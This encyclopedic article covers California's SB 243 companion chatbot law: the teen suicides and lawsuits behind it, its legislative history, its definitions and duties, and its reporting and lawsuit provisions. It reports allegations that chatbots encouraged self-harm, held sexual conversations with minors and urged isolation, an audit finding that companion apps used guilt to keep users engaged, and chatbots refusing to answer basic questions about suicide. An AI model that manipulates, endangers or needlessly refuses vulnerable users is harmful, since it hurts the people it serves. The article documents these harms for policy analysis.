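# California SB 243, the 2025 companion chatbot safety law

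## The teenage deaths behind the bill and its path through the Legislature

California Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) is a state law that sets safety rules for companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can act as a user's friend, partner or confidant. State Senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat from San Diego, wrote the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to operators, meaning people or companies that make a companion chatbot platform available to users in California. They must maintain a procedure for preventing suicide and self-harm content and give extra protections to users they know are under 18. People injured by a violation can sue the operator.

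The text Newsom signed remains in force in December 2026. On 1 January 2027, a second Padilla law, SB 1119 ("Adam's Law"), removes SB 243's duties toward known minors. A longer set of duties replaces them, most of which apply from 1 July 2027.

### How companion chatbots work and who uses them

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like, adaptive replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. Legislative committees used Character.AI and Replika as standard examples. On Character.AI, a user picks an existing character or creates one, gives it a name and an avatar, and talks with it by text or voice. Users have made millions of these characters, some of which imitate parents, girlfriends or therapists, according to a news report quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025). Replika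 lets a user choose a type of relationship and charges for some types, such as partner or spouse. Some companion apps charge about $10 to $20 a month for more control over the companion's appearance, traits and voice, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025).

Some platforms also try to bring back inactive users, for example by having the chatbot send an unprompted message saying it misses them. Others reward users with special messages, storylines or new personalities. AI News (2025), reposting a TechCrunch article, attributed this practice to both Replika and Character.AI. Critics think such rewards can be addictive, especially when users can't predict when they will come.

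General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini can fill the same role as companion chatbots, because many recall earlier conversations and use emotional language. This overlap became one of the main points of dispute over the bill.

Roughly half of teenagers report using companion chatbots, 24% of them at least weekly and 11% daily. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) took these figures from a February 2025 report by Minnesota's attorney general. They are a rough guide, because the committee gave no sample size, age range or question wording, and the result probably depends heavily on whether the survey counted ChatGPT as a companion. Legislators also heard that Character.AI had more than 20 million users of all ages, who spent an average of about two hours a day on it, but that estimate came from a website that compiles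 statistics.

### The cases that legislators cited

SB 243 is most closely tied to the case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. He had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot that played a fictional character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in federal court in Orlando that October. She alleged that its product had addictive features, drew her son into sexual conversations and encouraged him moments before his death. Garcia and the company later settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death.

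Garcia campaigned for the bill at a press conference in Sacramento on 8 July 2025, where she said the chatbot had never referred her son to a crisis hotline or broken character to tell him it was an AI, according to StateScoop's *Citing risk to kids, California bill targets controversial AI ‘companion’ chatbots* (2025). Her complaints correspond closely to two of the bill's requirements, the crisis referral and the notice that a chatbot is not human. Senator Steve Padilla's office reported in *California Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards* that she also testified at several hearings.

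A Texas family brought a second suit against Character.AI, over a 17-year-old boy with autism who survived. The family alleged that chatbots encouraged him to harm himself, held sexually explicit conversations with him and turned him against his parents. One chatbot allegedly suggested that killing them would be a justified response to limits on his screen time. The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that supported SB 243, told legislators that chatbot use had led to "a teen trying to kill his parents", although the committees' summaries of the Texas case describe no such attempt.

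Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023 after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots. Her family alleges that the chatbots manipulated her emotions, encouraged her to isolate herself and engaged her in sexual conversations. Her death came before Setzer's, but news of her family's lawsuit broke in mid-September 2025, a few days after the Legislature passed SB 243. The news may have added to the pressure on Newsom to sign the bill.

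Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His family's lawsuit became national news in late August, in time to affect the debate over the bill, which was then before the Assembly. The suit alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months, discouraged him from seeking help from his family and gave him information about suicide. Senator Steve Padilla responded by writing to every member of the Legislature to urge safeguards. Because Raine had used a general-purpose chatbot, the case also weakened the argument that only products marketed for companionship needed rules. Padilla's office and its allies later named the 2026 law after Raine.

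Official documents did not always distinguish allegations from facts. The Assembly's floor analysis in September 2025 stated as fact that ChatGPT had "coached" a Southern California teenager to suicide. In July 2026, the Assembly privacy committee described the same conduct as alleged. In several of these cases, the record shows that a teenager confided in a chatbot before dying. It is much harder to establish whether the teenager would have lived without the chatbot, or with a better-designed one, and neither the complaints nor the legislative analyses settle that question.

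Both companies changed their products after the lawsuits. On 2 September 2025 OpenAI announced that parents could soon link their accounts to a teenager's, control rules for age-appropriate behavior, and switch off features such as memory and chat history. They would also be notified if the system detected that the teenager was in acute distress. On 29 October 2025, sixteen days after Newsom signed SB 243, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from its chatbots, which the law does not require. It also introduced age verification, crisis resources and screen-time notifications. The changes came before any operator had to comply with SB 243, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection linked them to the lawsuits and wider concern about children.

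Meta also introduced parental controls for its chatbots in October 2025, including daily time limits and summaries of a teenager's chats. It had faced a backlash earlier that year over leaked internal rules that allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, as CalMatters (2025) reported.

### From introduction to the July text

Padilla introduced SB 243 on 30 January 2025. Its first supporters included child welfare advocates and researchers. One of them, Jodi Halpern, a professor of bioethics at the University of California, Berkeley, told the California Globe that she knew of no earlier bill of its kind in the country. Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, endorsed the bill on 3 February.

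By 28 March the bill had the main features that legislators would argue over for the next five months. It required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging users to spend more time with them. Operators would also have to show every user a notice that the chatbot was not human and have a third party audit each platform. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 12 to 0 on 8 April and suggested two changes, both of which were in the July text. It suggested specifying that the auditor must be independent and finding a better recipient for operators' annual reports than the Department of Health Care Services. The bill later named the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state's Department of Public Health, as the recipient.

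The full Senate passed the bill 28 to 5 on 3 June. (LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025) gives 28 to 4 in one roll-call entry, but the site's history of the bill and the official analyses give 28 to 5.) Padilla amended it again on 3 July, before its first Assembly hearing. The Assembly's privacy committee approved it 11 to 1 on 8 July, and its judiciary committee approved it 9 to 1 on 15 July.

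The technology industry made its fullest case against the bill at these hearings. TechNet, an association of technology executives, led a coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA). They mainly objected that the bill was too broad, because its definition of a companion chatbot covered general-purpose chatbots, which they said were less likely to deceive anyone. They also argued that the definition's terms were vague. They asked whether a chatbot that conducted a mock job interview would be meeting a user's "social needs", and whether one that could draw on earlier queries was sustaining a relationship. Robert Boykin of TechNet told the judiciary committee that the bill could also cover education software, according to the Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025).

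The coalition also argued that annual reports and outside audits would be expensive for makers of general-purpose chatbots and would do little to reduce risk. It considered repeated notices unnecessary because a 2018 California law already required some bots to identify themselves. It opposed private lawsuits and wanted only the state attorney general to enforce the law.

Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered most of these points in writing. They argued that excluding general-purpose chatbots would leave out part of the problem, because people had formed intense attachments to ChatGPT. They also wrote that memory of past conversations was what allowed a chatbot to build rapport over time. The large developers already detected signs of self-harm and referred users to crisis services, and staff thought it reasonable to assume that they counted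 how often they did so. Staff conceded that audits would be costly but thought that companies should not audit themselves.

TechNet warned that special disclosures to minors would force companies to verify users' ages, which it considered costly and intrusive. Committee staff replied that the bill required no such disclosures, only a notice to all users that companion chatbots might not suit some minors. Two months later, the bill did include special duties toward minors, but only those an operator knew to be under 18.

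### The amendments of 4 September

The bill changed more on 4 September 2025 than at any other point after its March amendments. LegiScan's history lists no other amendment after 3 July, so every difference between the July text and the law Newsom signed dates from 4 September. The table draws on two California Legislature documents, both titled *Senate Third Reading* (2025). One is a floor analysis of the July text, and the other covers the September text.

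| Subject | Text of 3 July 2025 | Text of 4 September 2025, later signed |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable rewards and prompts to use the chatbot more | Operators must take reasonable steps to prevent them | No provision |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | For every user, at the start and every three hours | For users whom the chatbot might mislead; known minors also get a disclosure and a reminder every three hours |
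| Independent audits | Regular audits, with a public summary | No provision |
| Exempt products | Chatbots used only for customer service | A longer list that includes some video game characters and smart speakers |
| Sexually explicit material | No provision | Reasonable measures to protect known minors |
| Lawsuits by injured people | Allowed | Allowed |

The amendments removed protections for users in general and added a few for known minors, including the rule on sexually explicit material and the reminder to take a break. They also rewrote the annual reporting requirement and delayed the first report until July 2027.

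The official summary of the changes was incomplete. It mentioned the narrower notices and the exemptions, and said that self-reporting had "replaced" the audits, although the July text had required both annual reports and audits. It did not mention the ban on unpredictable rewards, which is missing from the September list of provisions. The analysis gives no reason for the ban's removal, but free speech concerns are a plausible explanation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had argued that the ban violated the First Amendment, and Padilla had told the Assembly Judiciary Committee in July that he would keep working on such concerns.

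The Assembly approved the narrowed bill on 10 September by 59 votes to 1, with 20 members not voting, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 33 to 3. The same day, the Federal Trade Commission announced an investigation of seven technology companies over possible harm to children and teenagers from their chatbots.

### Supporters leave and opponents soften

The bill lost supporters because of the amendments. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2025) listed its registered supporters in July, including Common Sense Media; Tech Oversight California, a group that campaigns for regulation of large technology companies; and the American Academy of Pediatrics, California. The list of supporters in the California Senate Rules Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), verified on 10 September, included none of these three. Only three organizations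 remained: the California State Association of Psychiatrists, the California Initiative on Technology and Democracy, and the National AI Youth Council.

Sacha Haworth, Tech Oversight California's executive director, had explained her group's decision in a letter to Padilla on 7 September. Haworth (2025), in *SB 243*, gave four reasons:

- The amendments cut back the notices to users and set a very low standard for keeping sexual material from minors. They also tied protections to an operator's actual knowledge of a user's age, which she thought companies could easily ignore.
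- Video games and smart speakers gained exemptions, although chatbots in games were already interacting with children in harmful ways.
- Independent audits disappeared.
- Reporting would not begin until July 2027.

She did not list the loss of the reward ban among them. She argued more broadly that a weak law could be worse than none, because it would give parents a false sense of protection and other states might copy it. She told the press that the bill "does more harm than good", as KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* reported. The first of her four reasons is probably the most serious, because the September text gave operators an incentive not to know a user's age. The July text had created no such incentive, since an operator had to give the same notices to a 14-year-old and a 40-year-old.

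Many of the groups that left had another bill to support. AB 1064, written by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and sponsored by Common Sense Media, would have placed stricter limits on chatbots for children. That bill also helps explain why parts of the industry warmed to SB 243. Pluribus News, in *Tech groups back targeted AI chatbot regulation bill over broader approach*, reported that two groups backed by the technology and venture capital industries preferred Padilla's bill to Bauer-Kahan's.

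CCIA's position is less clear. CalMatters reported on the day of the signing that the association had dropped its opposition after the amendments, and quoted its view that the bill would protect children without "an overbroad ban on AI products". Yet the Senate's list of 10 September still includes CCIA among the opponents, alongside TechNet, the Chamber of Commerce, the Civil Justice Association of California and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. CCIA may have changed its position after that date, or the list may have been out of date. There is some evidence that it was out of date, because the same document includes the Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection to a reward ban that was no longer in the bill, and omits the Transparency Coalition from the supporters, although that group publicly thanked Padilla when the bill passed. The lists are better evidence of which groups took part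 than of where each stood in the final week.

TechNet had got part of what it wanted. The July floor analysis listed its objections to the bill's definition of a companion chatbot, to the burden of notices, reports and audits, and to private lawsuits. The September edition no longer included the objection about burden, but it kept the other two, and the bill's definition still covered general-purpose chatbots.

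Padilla defended the final version as a first step, saying the bill had to win enough votes, get the governor's signature and work once in force. His co-author, Senator Josh Becker, told TechCrunch that it dealt with the harms without demanding things that were technically impossible or "just a lot of paperwork for nothing". Becker's argument is easier to accept for the lost provisions on audits, which cost money, and reports, which take staff time, than for the one on manipulative rewards. The July text had asked only for "reasonable steps" against such rewards, and operators choose whether to build them.

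Padilla and Bauer-Kahan supported each other's bills and hoped Newsom would sign both, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*. Bauer-Kahan voted for SB 243 in the Assembly even after the September amendments. Newsom received SB 243 on 22 September and signed it three weeks later, but vetoed Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064. Padilla called the new safeguards a "bedrock for further regulation".

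## Which chatbots the law covers and what operators must do

SB 243 covers chatbots based on what they can do, regardless of how their makers market them. Operators have some duties to every user in California and a few more to users they know are minors. Adam's Law removes these extra duties on 1 January 2027.

### The definition

Under section 22601 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a companion chatbot is an AI system with four features:

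- It has a natural language interface, so people can write or speak to it in ordinary sentences. Nearly every current chatbot does.
- It gives adaptive, human-like responses. A help menu that returns fixed answers would probably fail this test.
- It is capable of meeting a user's social needs, for example by showing human-like traits. The law does not define social needs, but the word "capable" means that a chatbot can qualify even if its maker intended it for other work.
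- It is able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions.

The last feature follows the words "including by", so it could be a separate requirement or just one way for a chatbot to meet social needs. Eichen and Leong (2026) treat it as a requirement in *Adam's Law*, a law firm's guide to the 2026 act, and think a chatbot must be able to recall a user's past interactions to qualify. But SB 243 never mentions stored user history, while New York's companion chatbot law does, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. It is therefore less certain that SB 243 covers a chatbot without memory than one with it.

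The operator must meet the law's requirements, wherever it is based. Character.AI, for example, is responsible even for characters that its users wrote.

### The exemptions and four test cases

The law exempts three kinds of product. The first is bots used only for customer service, a business's own operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance. The second is video game characters that can discuss only the game, and not mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. The third is stand-alone voice devices, such as smart speakers, that do not sustain a relationship with the user or give replies likely to provoke an emotional response. A speaker that remembered its owner's troubles and asked about them the next day would probably not be exempt.

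The law clearly covers Character.AI, because its users return to characters with names and personalities and no exemption fits. A shop's help bot that only tracks orders and handles returns is clearly exempt. If the shop let customers chat with the bot about their day, the bot would lose the exemption, but the law would cover it only if it also met the definition of a companion chatbot.

A game character that can discuss mental health is not exempt, even if no player ever raises the subject. It is probably a companion chatbot if it remembers players between sessions, but otherwise it might not be.

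The most important dispute over the law's scope is whether it covers ChatGPT with memory switched on. In July 2025, Assembly Judiciary Committee staff distinguished general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini from Replika and Character.AI, whose makers design them to form lasting, personalized bonds. But the same staff gave an OpenAI model as an example of the problem, writing that GPT-4o had reportedly endorsed a user's decision to stop taking psychiatric medication.

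A year later, staff of another committee, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, took the opposite view in *SB 1119* (2026), writing that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots". They cited the systems' memory and emotional language, and noted that many also use the first person and flatter their users. They added that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promoted ChatGPT's ability to "act like a friend".

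The 2026 view fits the text better. The law's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, whereas the Judiciary Committee distinguished chatbots by what their makers designed them for. ChatGPT also has too many uses to be exempt as a productivity tool. But neither analysis binds a court, and the 2026 one came too late to be evidence of what legislators meant in 2025.

Lawyers Eichen and Leong also conclude that the law's definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, because a system only has to be capable of meeting a user's social needs when prompted. But the Future of Privacy Forum expects it to remain unclear whether the law covers such products.

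### Duties to every user

An operator must give a clear and conspicuous notice that its chatbot is artificial if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. One confused user is not enough to trigger this duty. The test is hard to apply because people who install an AI companion app usually know the companion is not human, but parents have reported chatbots that claimed to be human when talking to children. Levi, McTigue and Slawe note in *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* that the law does not explain how to apply the test, and they suggest that companies consider giving the notice anyway because of the risk of lawsuits.

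An operator must not let its chatbot engage with any user, adult or child, unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

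Section 22604 also requires operators to warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. The warning must appear in the app, in the browser or wherever else people use the chatbot. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to this warning in 2025, arguing that it wrongly assumes all such chatbots pose risks to minors.

### Duties toward known minors

Until the end of 2026, section 22602(c) places three further duties on an operator that knows a user is a minor. The operator must tell the minor that they are interacting with AI, even if a reasonable person would already realize it. At least every three hours during a continuing interaction, it must remind the minor to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit visual material or directly stating that the minor should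 engage in sexually explicit conduct.

Suppose a 15-year-old chats with a companion character for seven hours on a Saturday in December 2026. What the operator owes depends on whether it knows the user's age:

| Protection | Operator knows the user is 15 | Operator does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Required | Required |
| Crisis referral if the user expresses suicidal thoughts | Required | Required |
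| Notice that the chatbot is AI | Required | Required only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person |
| Break reminders | At least two, by the third and sixth hours | None |
| Measures against sexually explicit images and direct sexual urging | Required | None |

Even the 15-year-old whom the operator knows to be a minor might not see both reminders. The law requires them "by default", which suggests that a user could turn them off, and it does not reserve that choice for parents. It also does not specify how long a pause must be to end a continuing interaction. If an operator restarted the timer after every short pause, a teenager who took two well-spaced ten-minute breaks in those seven hours would get no reminders.

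### What an operator has to know

The law does not define "knows". An operator that records a birth date at sign-up presumably knows the user's age. It is less clear whether the operator knows a user's age if the user mentions ninth grade to a chatbot, or if the operator's software estimates that the user is probably 15. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the answer may depend on what information the operator collects, and on a separate California law, AB 1043.

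Under AB 1043's form of age assurance, phones and computers send apps a signal with the user's age bracket. A developer that receives the signal is treated as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, as Eichen and Leong explain. This starts in 2027, by which time SB 243's duties toward known minors will have ended, so the signals will matter for Adam's Law instead.

SB 243 itself does not require operators to ask users' ages, and its rules for minors do not apply to operators that merely should have known a user was a minor. The break reminders probably give operators little reason to avoid asking, because an operator could easily show them to everyone. Operators of apps that sell romantic or sexual features have a stronger reason, since learning that a user is 15 means restricting part of the product. A court might treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the text does not require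 it to.

### What the sexual-content rule leaves out

The rule on sexual content is narrow even when the operator knows the user is a minor. It covers visual material and direct statements that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct. It does not clearly cover sexual role-play in text or speech, which was part of the allegations in the Setzer and Peralta lawsuits.

The rule also does not cover romance or secrecy. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about parents' reports of chatbots with adult personas that pursued romantic relationships with children and told the children to hide the relationships from their parents. A chatbot could do both without producing an image or directly urging a child to have sex. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which quoted the letter, summarized SB 243 as preventing chatbots from producing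 "sexually explicit material", but the law's wording is narrower.

### Whether AI reminders help

Laws that require AI reminders are based on the assumption that people will become less attached to a chatbot if they remember that it is an AI. Researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo challenged that assumption in February 2026, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They argued that people often confide in a chatbot because they know it is not human and will not judge them, and that confiding strengthens the attachment. They also warned that a reminder could make an isolated person feel more alone and, in the most extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thoughts.

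Their article is an opinion paper based on other people's studies, so it does not measure the effect of reminders every three hours. They want researchers to study when reminders help and when chatbots should pause them. They also want research on the best wording (Michigan State University, 2026).

Better evidence supports their starting point, that people can know a chatbot is artificial and still become attached to it. *Digital Companionship* (2025) describes Replika and ChatGPT users who remained aware that their chatbots were artificial. Most of the Replika users still reported emotional connections at least as strong as those with people. Reminders alone are therefore unlikely to prevent attachment in users like these, though they may still be useful to a child who is unsure what a chatbot is.

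The chatbot's next message may also undermine a break reminder by encouraging the user to stay. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit of six major companion apps, five of which responded to goodbyes with manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt. The tactics significantly increased engagement. SB 243 does not prohibit them because legislators removed the provision against encouraging people to use a chatbot more.

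The same article cites a trial that gives some reason to doubt that companion chatbots are inherently addictive. The trial assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after it ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

### What makes a crisis protocol adequate

Apart from requiring a crisis referral, SB 243 sets few standards for a protocol. The Electronic Frontier Foundation complained in 2025 that the phrase "including, but not limited to" left operators unsure what would be enough, and the phrase is still in the law. The law does not specify how well an operator must detect indirect statements. Because the duty is to maintain a protocol, it is unclear whether a failure in one conversation would violate the law.

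*SAFE-Teen* (2026), a research test that uses simulated teenagers, sets more detailed standards. Its 22 criteria for safe replies include whether a chatbot recognizes different levels of suicide risk and whether it helps a teenager identify a trusted adult.

A stricter protocol would have drawbacks. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that operators may have to monitor conversations and keep sensitive information about users' mental health to detect suicidal thoughts. Operators might also block educational content about suicide, because the law does not distinguish it from harmful content. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which some chatbots refused to answer even "What is suicide?"

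Most leading chatbots now recommend outside help when a user first discloses suicidal thoughts. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026, that each began with such a disclosure. The chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply in 99.7% of them.

The scripted user then refused help up to ten times. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through an average of 9.94 refusals, compared with 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5. In all five comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner. But after the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies, while the Claude models asked about it in nearly every reply after a refusal, so the most persistent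 chatbot was not clearly the safest.

SB 243 requires a referral but does not address what should happen if the user refuses it. Results from Nepal and colleagues expose this gap. The researchers do not claim to know how persistent a chatbot should be, and they tested the models without the instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add.

Companion apps did much worse than general-purpose chatbots in a test of products as the public uses them. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations with simulated users who were considering or planning suicide. An AI judge counted harmful behaviors, such as validating harmful beliefs or minimizing the user's distress. Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general-purpose chatbots, though one of these, Grok 4.3, averaged 12.0.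 The simulated users were Singaporean, and companies may run different safeguards in California, so the results do not show that either app broke the law. They do suggest that we can infer little about companion apps from good results for general-purpose chatbots.

### Whether people use crisis referrals

A referral can help only if the chatbot recognizes the risk and the user acts on the advice. Zuromski and colleagues, who work for the crisis service Crisis Text Line, reviewed studies in which chatbots were worse at recognizing risk when users hinted at it or revealed it gradually, as teenagers often do. They consider a phone number the bare minimum. In one interview study they cite, none of the adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis reported using a crisis line after a referral, and some found the referral distressing. The reviewers found no research on whether young people use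 the services that chatbots recommend.

*The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* reports interviews with 15 users of digital mental health tools, 11 of whom had received emergency numbers. Some said the numbers had helped, while others saw them as a token gesture. People who liked the tool overall tended to like the referral too.

Two randomized trials tested whether addressing people's reasons for avoiding crisis services would make them more likely to seek help. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, studied 1,580 users of Koko, a peer-support app, whose posts suggested they were in crisis. Only 21.8% said they were very likely to use the services the app listed. In one group, the app offered reluctant users short messages that answered common fears, such as that calling a hotline would bring the police.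 Among people who responded to a follow-up survey, use of crisis services was 23% higher in that group. However, only 41.3% of participants responded, and one of the researchers had co-founded Koko.

A later Dutch trial was less encouraging. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) studied visitors to a helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts but little intention of making contact. Of the 772 who finished, 33.1% of those who saw tailored messages clicked a direct link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who saw standard advice. The difference was not statistically significant, although the first group said they were somewhat more likely to make contact later. About a third of the reluctant visitors in each group clicked the link, so a direct link may work better than a phone number alone, but the trial did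 not test this.

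## Reporting, private lawsuits and compliance since January 2026

SB 243 requires operators to report to the Office of Suicide Prevention every year, starting in July 2027. It also lets people sue operators over injuries caused by a violation. Adam's Law leaves both provisions in place. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of a lawsuit that relies on SB 243.

### What operators must report

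Section 22603 requires each operator to report three things:

- the number of crisis referrals it issued in the preceding calendar year
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation by users
- its protocols for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal ideation or actions.

The first reports should cover referrals made in 2026. An operator that kept no records that year may be unable to give a full count.

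The report must not identify users or include any personal information about them. It can include only the three listed items, so operators can't add their number of users or a breakdown by age. The Office of Suicide Prevention must post data from the reports on its website. The law requires operators to publish only the details of their suicide and self-harm protocols, although an article in the Daily Journal stated that they must post the report data.

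Operators must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The Daily Journal noted that the law offers no guidance on which methods qualify. The rule's scope is also unclear, because operators don't have to report how many users had suicidal thoughts. It probably governs how an operator decides who should get a referral.

### What a count of referrals can reveal

Suppose operators A and B each have 10,000 users who express suicidal thoughts once during 2026. A detects 90% of them and reports 9,000 referrals, while B detects 30% and reports 3,000. Someone comparing these totals on the state's website might think B's users were safer, although B missed 7,000 people and A missed 1,000. If A also sent 2,000 referrals to people who were not at risk, such as students asking about a novel, its total would rise to 11,000, and the report would not show that some were unnecessary.

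The total also depends on what counts as a referral. Nepal and colleagues found that some chatbots repeat their advice to seek help each time a user refuses, while others soon stop. If every repetition counts, a chatbot that keeps repeating its advice would produce many more referrals from the same number of users. The law doesn't specify whether advice in the chatbot's own reply counts, or only a separate notice from the platform.

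The referral count will still help identify operators that should explain their figures, such as a large one that reports almost no referrals, or one whose total falls by three quarters while its number of users stays the same.

The July 2025 bill would have required different numbers. Operators would have reported how many interactions they detected that contained suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject, according to the Assembly Judiciary Committee. The first number would have had the same weakness as a count of referrals, since A would have reported 9,000 cases and B 3,000. The second would have given the public some information about the chatbots' own failures, at least those that operators noticed, but the final law doesn't require operators to report a count of failures.

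The final text of SB 243 does not require operators to report a figure for suicidal ideation detected among minors, though one of the bill's remaining supporters seems to have expected it to. In a letter that the California Senate Rules Committee quoted in September 2025, the California State Association of Psychiatrists praised the bill for requiring operators to report this.

Some companies can already produce broader estimates. OpenAI's data suggested that roughly 560,000 of its weekly users may show signs of psychosis- or mania-related emergencies, according to a newspaper report cited by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A similar estimate for suicidal thoughts would help put the referral count in context, but an operator would have to publish it separately.

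Besides publishing data from the operators' reports, the state plans to use it to develop policy recommendations. The California Department of Public Health's *State Highlights Mental Health Resources for California Youth* (2025) announced that the department would review the data for this purpose and expected to learn about the "scope and nuances" of suicide-related issues on the platforms. The reports should show what kinds of help operators offer, but the department can't determine the scope of the problem from them without knowing how many cases each operator missed.

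The department told legislators that it could collect and publish the data with its existing staff. It does not appear to have issued a reporting form or guidance yet. Without common definitions, operators may count referrals differently, which would make their 2026 totals hard to compare.

### Who can sue, and for how much

Section 22605 lets a person sue if they suffer an injury in fact as a result of a violation. They can obtain an injunction, reasonable legal fees and costs, and damages equal to their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The section refers to "a person" rather than "a user", so a parent who suffered an injury of their own might also be able to sue.

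An injury in fact is a concrete harm that has happened or is imminent. Assembly Judiciary Committee staff listed self-harm, a worsened mental health condition and a diagnosable psychological injury as possible examples. A user could have a claim if a chatbot failed to give a required crisis referral and the user then suffered a mental health episode.

The injury must also result from the violation, so SB 243 doesn't make an operator liable for everything its chatbot tells a vulnerable user. Causation may be the hardest part to prove. Someone who sues over a missing referral has to show that the referral would have made a difference, and there is little research on whether people act on referrals from chatbots.

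The law also doesn't explain how to count violations. Suppose an operator knows that a user is 15, and she chats for just over six hours without a break on each of the 30 days of November 2026. Because of a software fault, she gets neither of the two reminders due each day. If she can prove that this caused her an injury costing $20,000, her damages could vary widely:

| Method of counting | Violations | Total at $1,000 each | Damages |
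|---|---|---|---|
| Each missed reminder | 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Each day with a missed reminder | 30 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| The fault as a whole | 1 | $1,000 | $20,000 (her actual losses) |

If she suffered no injury, she would get nothing under any of these methods. If the same fault affected 1,000 teenagers, each would have to prove an injury.

The reminder rule disappears from SB 243 on 1 January 2027. Adam's Law contains no clause preserving claims over earlier violations, so a court may have to decide whether a plaintiff could still sue in 2027 over a violation from November 2026. The duty to maintain a suicide and self-harm protocol continues, but violations of that duty are also hard to count. An operator without a protocol might commit a single violation or one for every conversation it allowed.

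### The argument over trivial violations

TechNet argued in 2025 that private lawsuits would punish operators for trivial mistakes, such as a glitch that prevented a three-hour notice from appearing. It said that if only the attorney general could sue, companies could ask a regulator for guidance and would learn more from public judgments than from private settlements.

Assembly Judiciary Committee staff replied that a procedural lapse without actual harm would not support a claim. They also assumed that anyone with a valid claim would almost certainly have lost more than $1,000, so the minimum would rarely matter.

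Their reply largely answers TechNet's example, because an operator should owe no damages for a missed notice that harms nobody. It is less reassuring about a small fault that contributes to harm. The 15-year-old above had losses of $20,000, but a court that counted every reminder would award her three times as much. When industry groups criticized a draft of another bill, Adam's Law, in 2026, they similarly treated each missed periodic notice as a separate violation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

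TechNet's point about settlements was stronger. The Garcia case against Character.AI settled, so other companies got no final ruling on what a safe chatbot requires. But if only the attorney general could enforce the law, injured users would depend on that office's budget and priorities.

### Whether public prosecutors can enforce the law

SB 243 doesn't name a public enforcer or set civil penalties. Prosecutors can probably still enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. That law prohibits unlawful business practices, which include violations of SB 243, and section 22606 preserves an operator's duties and liabilities under other laws.

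The wording of Adam's Law supports this view. It bars private lawsuits under the Unfair Competition Law over violations of its rules, a ban that would be unnecessary if violations of a chatbot law could never support such a suit. SB 243 has no similar ban. But Adam's Law also expressly authorizes public prosecutors to sue, and an operator could argue that legislators would have done the same in SB 243 if they had wanted public enforcement. The first argument seems stronger because the Unfair Competition Law applies to businesses generally, but no court appears to have decided the question.

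Public enforcement would matter most for the annual reports. A missing report would rarely injure an individual user, so private lawsuits are unlikely to make a reluctant operator file one.

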